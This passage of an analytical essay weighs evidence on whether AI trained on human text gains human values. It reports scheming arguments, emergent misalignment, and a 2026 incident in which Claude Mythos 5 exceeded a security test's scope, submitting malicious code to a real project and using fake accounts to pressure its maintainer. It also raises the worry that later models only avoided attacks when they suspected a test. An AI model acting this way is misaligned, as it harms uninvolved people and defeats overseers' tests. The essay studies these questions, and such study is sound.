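Yudkowsky separately answers the argument from human data by saying that predicting people isn't the same as being like them. He argued in 2023 that a language model learns to predict human errors, and that doing this well can require abilities that the people making the errors lack. He compared the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. The same could be true of values, since a model might know enough about kindness to write convincingly as a kind person without being kind.

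On the podcast, Yudkowsky also guessed that an AI heavily trained on human text to predict humans might come to like tiny "pseudo-things" that count as human by its definition but are much easier to predict. He called this a "very unreliable wild guess". Pope replied in his post that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal, much as water runs downhill but doesn't dig out lakebeds to get lower. He added that human brains constantly predict what we are about to see, yet people don't sit in dark rooms to make prediction easier.

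Commenters were less sure. One pointed out that Yudkowsky's guess was about liking predictable things, which isn't the same as valuing accurate prediction. Another suspected that our taste for regular patterns in art comes from something similar. A third had suffered a stroke that made everything look strange, and remembered the dark, predictable hospital room as "a huge relief". Pope then edited the post to say that he had overclaimed a bit, though he still thought few people care much about predicting what they see. Neither side has real evidence about which goals prediction produces, but the example shows how an alien goal could come from human data.

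Human text also covers some situations much better than others. According to Pope, developers can generally instil a behaviour more easily when more data demonstrate it. He argues that human values are therefore a comparatively easy target, since people have written a great many examples of acting on them. But by the same principle, text should help less with choices that no human has faced. One commenter observed that much of medical ethics is about how hard it is to be both a doctor and a human, so it may not tell us how an automated doctor should behave. The problem would be worse for an AI that could do things no person or institution has done.

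Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares returned to human data in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, addresses whether such training makes an AI more inclined to care about what humans care about, and answers, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." It compares this to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, rather than the works of Shakespeare, and correcting their typos. The monkeys become astronomically more likely to succeed, but are "still astronomically out of luck".

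An outcome can remain very unlikely even after its odds improve greatly. *Hamlet* opens with "Who's there?", which is ten characters if we ignore punctuation and capitals. A monkey with 26 letters and a space bar has about 1 chance in 206 trillion of typing it on the first attempt. If success were a million times more likely, the chance would still be only 1 in 206 million. But the example works because we know that monkeys hit keys more or less at random. Training on human text is a very different process, and a small language model trained on *Hamlet* can easily type its first line. The comparison therefore depends on the claim Pope disputes, that human values remain an extremely unlikely result even after training on human text.

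In November 2025, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, made the broader complaint that the book relies on parables and vague theory instead of evidence, doesn't state its premises clearly, and offers no theory that data could refute. This seems fair for the monkeys, at least. The argument from inductive bias withstands the complaint better, because researchers can train networks on ambiguous data and then test them on cases where the possible lessons would lead to different behavior.

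Another reply to the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, questions whether alien motives would have to be disastrous. Image classifiers already work in somewhat inhuman ways, and some altered pictures fool them but wouldn't fool a person. They are still reliable enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training data. AIs with strange motives might similarly behave well enough in practice. But the essay calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on such drives to keep an AI that is smarter than us from seeking power, so the comparison justifies only somewhat less pessimism.

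Human-like motives might not be safe either. A commenter on Pope's post imagined two AIs. A random one would have a 99% chance of killing us and a 1% chance of letting us thrive. With a more human-like one, we would thrive in 90% of cases and die in 9%, and in the remaining 1% the AI would torture us. The commenter wasn't sure which was preferable, because a mind with no interest in people would have no interest in hurting them. The figures are made up, and I suspect most people would choose the more human-like AI, but the example shows why judging an AI by its similarity to humans is a poor substitute for examining its motives.

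### Counting goals

In February 2024, Belrose and Pope extended the critique in an essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly criticized an argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had discussed in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. According to this argument, far more goals would give an AI a reason to scheme than would make it behave well for its own sake, so training will probably produce a schemer unless something steers it away.

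Belrose and Pope replied that an argument of the same form would lead to the false conclusion that neural networks can't generalise. Suppose a network trained to sort pictures into ten classes is tested on 10,000 new ones. There are 10^10,000 ways to label the new pictures, and nearly all of them are correct for only about 10% of the pictures. If every labelling were equally likely, we would expect the network to do no better than chance. Real networks do far better, so this way of counting possibilities must be wrong. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting goals gives us no reason to expect scheming. They also doubted that a network contains a separate goal that training could set to one thing or another.

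I think the best reply came from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. He argued that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways a network can implement each function rather than the functions it can compute, because simple functions can usually be implemented in many more ways than complex ones.

Suppose a program for sorting the pictures is a string of 1,000 bits. If a general sorting rule takes 100 bits to write, the other 900 can be anything, so 2^900 strings implement the rule. If memorising the training answers takes 900 particular bits, only 100 are left for everything the program does with new pictures, so only 2^100 strings memorise. A random string that fits the training data is then overwhelmingly likely to contain the general rule. Counting strings this way favours generalisation, which is what we see.

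Counting implementations is also closer to how training works. In the discussion of Bensinger's essay, one participant cited research in which SGD had much the same inductive bias as drawing random weights until a network fit the data. If that holds for large models, the share of weight settings that implement a goal is a reasonable first guess at that goal's probability. So Belrose and Pope's title is too strong, since some counting arguments provide evidence.

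But Hubinger's correction doesn't show that scheming or alien goals would get the most weight in the count. That depends on how much information it takes to specify each goal in a network that has already learned from human text. Such a network probably has a concept of what is good for people, so the goal of caring about people should take less information to specify. It probably also has a concept of what its graders will approve of, and pursuing either goal produces the same behaviour on most of the training data. If caring about people took 25 bits to specify and pleasing the graders took 20, pleasing the graders would be favoured by 2^5, or 32 to 1. Swapping the two numbers would reverse the odds, and nobody knows how to measure either number for a real model.

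## What trained models show about their likeness to humans

People in this debate often treat three questions as one: whether AI models resemble each other, whether their concepts resemble ours, and whether they share our values and act on them. The two papers Pope cited address only the first. Researchers have since tested all three kinds of likeness, and the results differ considerably.

### How alike models are

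Much of this work concerns the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they get larger and are trained on more data, even if one is trained only on images and another only on text.

Their test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a caption. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model encoded most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model encoded most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score is the average share of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second, and chance would give about 0.01. Better language models had higher scores when paired with the vision models.

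Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more pictures. One pair of models scored 0.135 on the original set but only 0.008 with 15 million pictures. In a small collection, two models can produce the same match simply because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's closest match might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption naming the same make of car. But the score stayed steady when the lists of matches grew in proportion to the collection, so the two kinds of model agree about broad categories. Models of the same kind agreed about much more. Six language models ranked the fine differences within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

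Koepke and colleagues also found that, among recent language models, agreement with vision models levels off as scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge rise. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, used detailed captions written by people and found that language models that did better on a general-knowledge exam did agree more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66). Skill at mathematics was not significantly linked to agreement. The best agreement scores between vision and language models passed 0.3, still far below the roughly 0.5 that models of the same kind reach.

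Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether models also use their representations in the same way. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word. This direction is *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*, where *u* is the word's vector at the output layer and *J* is the average effect that a small change at the chosen layer has on the final layer. They compared the layout of these directions across 23 language models from five families, scoring similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same layout). The average score in late layers was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words.

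Murphy and Brostow then took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a model trained only on text, rotated it to fit a model that handles images, and added it to the second model's encoding of a dog photo. The second model's output then described an elephant. They had fitted the rotation on other words, so the two models must arrange these concepts in much the same way.

Some of the likeness between models does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between networks with random weights and only 0.612 between trained ones, which suggests that a shared architecture can produce high scores by itself. The paper also found that language models are more alike in how they process their inputs than in how they reason about them. The random-weight baseline should matter less for Murphy and Brostow's result, because there is no reason to expect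 a network with random weights to put "dog" near "cat".

This evidence fairly strongly supports Pope's claim that similar data lead to similar representations. The gap between vision and language models also supports it, since the gap appears where the data differ most, although the training objectives differ too. But none of these comparisons includes a human, so the models could all resemble one another and still be unlike us.

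### Whether their concepts are ours

Fewer studies compare models with people. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models converge on shared meanings that reflect subtle distinctions in human judgements. It also cites earlier work in which encodings from language models sometimes explained activity in the brain's high-level visual areas better than dedicated vision models did. These findings moderately support Pope, at least for ordinary pictures and sentences.

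Unusual inputs give a different result. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a network's "perceptual manifold", the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". Their images had 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so each was a point in 3,072 dimensions. To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave "cat" a probability of at least 90%. Many of the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

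They estimated that the network's set filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class filled about 20. Those two figures come from different measures. One is the participation ratio,

*d* = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. It gives about 3,060 for the network and about 10 for natural images. The other measure estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring samples and gives at least 500 against about 20. Either way the gap is enormous.

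But the comparison isn't quite fair, because natural photographs are only some of the images that people would recognise. If someone adds faint random noise to every pixel of a cat photo, people still see a cat. The set of images people recognise therefore also extends in all 3,072 dimensions, though perhaps only slightly in most of them. The sampling method can also raise the participation ratio. Pure random noise has a ratio of 3,072, so samples that began as noise and changed little would score almost as high whatever the network had learned. The ratio also stays the same if the whole cloud of samples shrinks evenly, so it can't measure the set's volume.

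One of the team's own checks supports this doubt. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the set for a meaningless string of letters had about as many dimensions as the set for "a photo of a bedroom", so we can learn little about a concept from the number of dimensions.

The noise that a network confidently classifies as a cat is better evidence than the 3,060 figure. It is a visual counterpart of the "pseudo-things" in Yudkowsky's guess about an AI that likes whatever counts as human by its own definition. A network can classify nearly every photograph as we would and still have a concept whose clearest examples are unrecognisable to us. This moderately supports Yudkowsky's view of systems that search hard for whatever best fits a concept. However, Salvatore and colleagues tested image classifiers and CLIP, not the language models that now do most AI work. Among 18 networks,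 those that were harder to fool had lower-dimensional sets, so training can probably narrow the gap.

### What pretraining data do to behaviour

Language models first learn to predict text in a long stage called pretraining. Developers then turn them into assistants with further training, called post-training. If data matter most, as Pope claims, different pretraining text should produce different behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Alignment Pretraining*.

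The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. Each model then answered questions that offered an AI assistant two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table gives the share of answers that chose the misaligned action.

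| Pretraining text | Questions that the added documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The gap narrowed but remained after all the models received identical post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

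This is strong evidence that data shape behaviour, since the architecture and training method stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence that *human* data pull an AI towards human values, because the largest improvement came from documents that other AI models had written, and removing what people write about AI also helped. Apparently a model can learn from human text how people behave and, separately, how people expect an AI to behave. A model that picks at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% doesn't indicate a strong bias towards misbehaviour. The test is also limited, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

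*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took a similar approach, adding first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start were best at following the intended principles and handling moral dilemmas. But Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so the best timing is unclear.

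Good data may not settle everything, either, because inductive bias still matters. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a result in Bayesian statistics that gives each solution a cost of roughly

*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the solution's average error, and λ now stands for its complexity. The solution with the lowest cost is the most probable. Suppose a simple, misaligned solution has an average error 0.001 higher than the intended one, but a λ that is 50 lower. The misaligned solution stays ahead until there are about 670,000 examples. SGD doesn't follow this formula exactly, but the calculation shows how a learner could prefer the wrong lesson even when the data slightly favour the right one.

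### From bad code to bad advice

Researchers can also change a finished model's character with a small amount of extra training, called fine-tuning. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's summary, the new version did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity. The team calls this effect emergent misalignment.

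When the same kind of code appears as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment goes away. The code is nearly identical in both cases, so the model must be learning from what the code implies about its author's intentions.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a few directions in the model's internal activity that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to a model without fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, similarly found that a model's activity before fine-tuning predicts how misaligned its answers to particular questions will become. The explanation is still contested. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also notes that the measured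 rates depend on who or what judges the answers and the threshold they use.

If the explanation in terms of existing characters is right, it supports Pope's view of where bad behaviour comes from, because the model takes on a villain that it probably learned from human writing, rather than becoming a random possible mind. But this is little reassurance about safety, because a small dataset was enough to make the model act as the villain. Good behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial traits improved behaviour on new tests, and that some of the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

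### More reinforcement learning

In 2023 Pope described powerful learners as mostly predicting their environment, with a little reinforcement learning (RL) on top. In late 2025 Karpathy wrote that developers were fine-tuning models with RL more and more, but he gave no figures. Tice and colleagues, citing reports on two families of open models, say that pretraining still typically accounts for most of the computing and data. RL has grown, but these accounts don't show how much of the training of leading commercial models it makes up.

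Reinforcement learning's (RL's) share of computing may be a poor guide to its influence. If a model writes 10,000 words to solve a problem and is graded only pass or fail, the grade carries at most one bit of information. Predicting 10,000 words of human text gives the model a correction at every word. RL could therefore use half of the computing and still supply a tiny fraction of the information. But a few bits can matter a great deal if they concern which goals the model pursues. Ten bits are enough to change the odds from 32 to 1 in favour of a goal to 32 to 1 against it.

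Karpathy also gives reasons besides RL for thinking language models are unlike animals. Animals are social, and he thinks their brains devote a great deal of effort to bonding, forming coalitions and telling friends from enemies. They also have bodies to keep alive and learn throughout their lives, while a language model typically starts each conversation from the same fixed weights. Failing at almost anything important can kill an animal, so evolution favours general competence. A language model can miscount the letters in a word and still be used, which may be why its abilities are so uneven.

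Karpathy calls language models "humanity's 'first contact' with non-animal intelligence". This is only modest support for Yudkowsky's conclusion over Pope's, because Karpathy argues from the pressures that shape models and does not measure their values. It weakens Pope's comparison between brains and language models more than it weakens Pope's claim about human text, since Karpathy agrees that models first learn to imitate that text and that everything else is added to this imitation. Researchers can test how much the additions change a model's conduct.

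### Knowing that an attack is harmful

In a security test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst of these, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

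During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the model's behaviour by replaying the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of these included, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample.

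The model had attacked despite evidence that a real person would suffer. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

A system can know a norm and not act on it. Training can reward a model for judging correctly when someone asks it about harm, but in a long task, training may mostly reward it for finishing. What the model has learned about harm affects the steps it chooses in that task only if training has connected the two. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over less well to long, difficult tasks, and that other training favoured completing them, but they call their evidence for these causes relatively indirect.

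The model's reasoning was also biased. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found favoured the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", which people also engage in. The incident therefore isn't good evidence that Mythos 5 has alien goals. But it is a strong reason not to infer human-like conduct from human-like concepts, which supports Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting people and being like them.

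The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. Two other models never did. If the two Mythos models learned from broadly similar human text, that text can't by itself explain such a large difference. In September 2026, after examining a separate incident, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time. It thought that updated environments for RL and alignment training were responsible, though it couldn't find a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

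Even the improvement is hard to interpret. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, whereas Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the newer models had learned not to attack people or only not to attack them during a test, much as a punished child may learn not to steal or only not to get caught.
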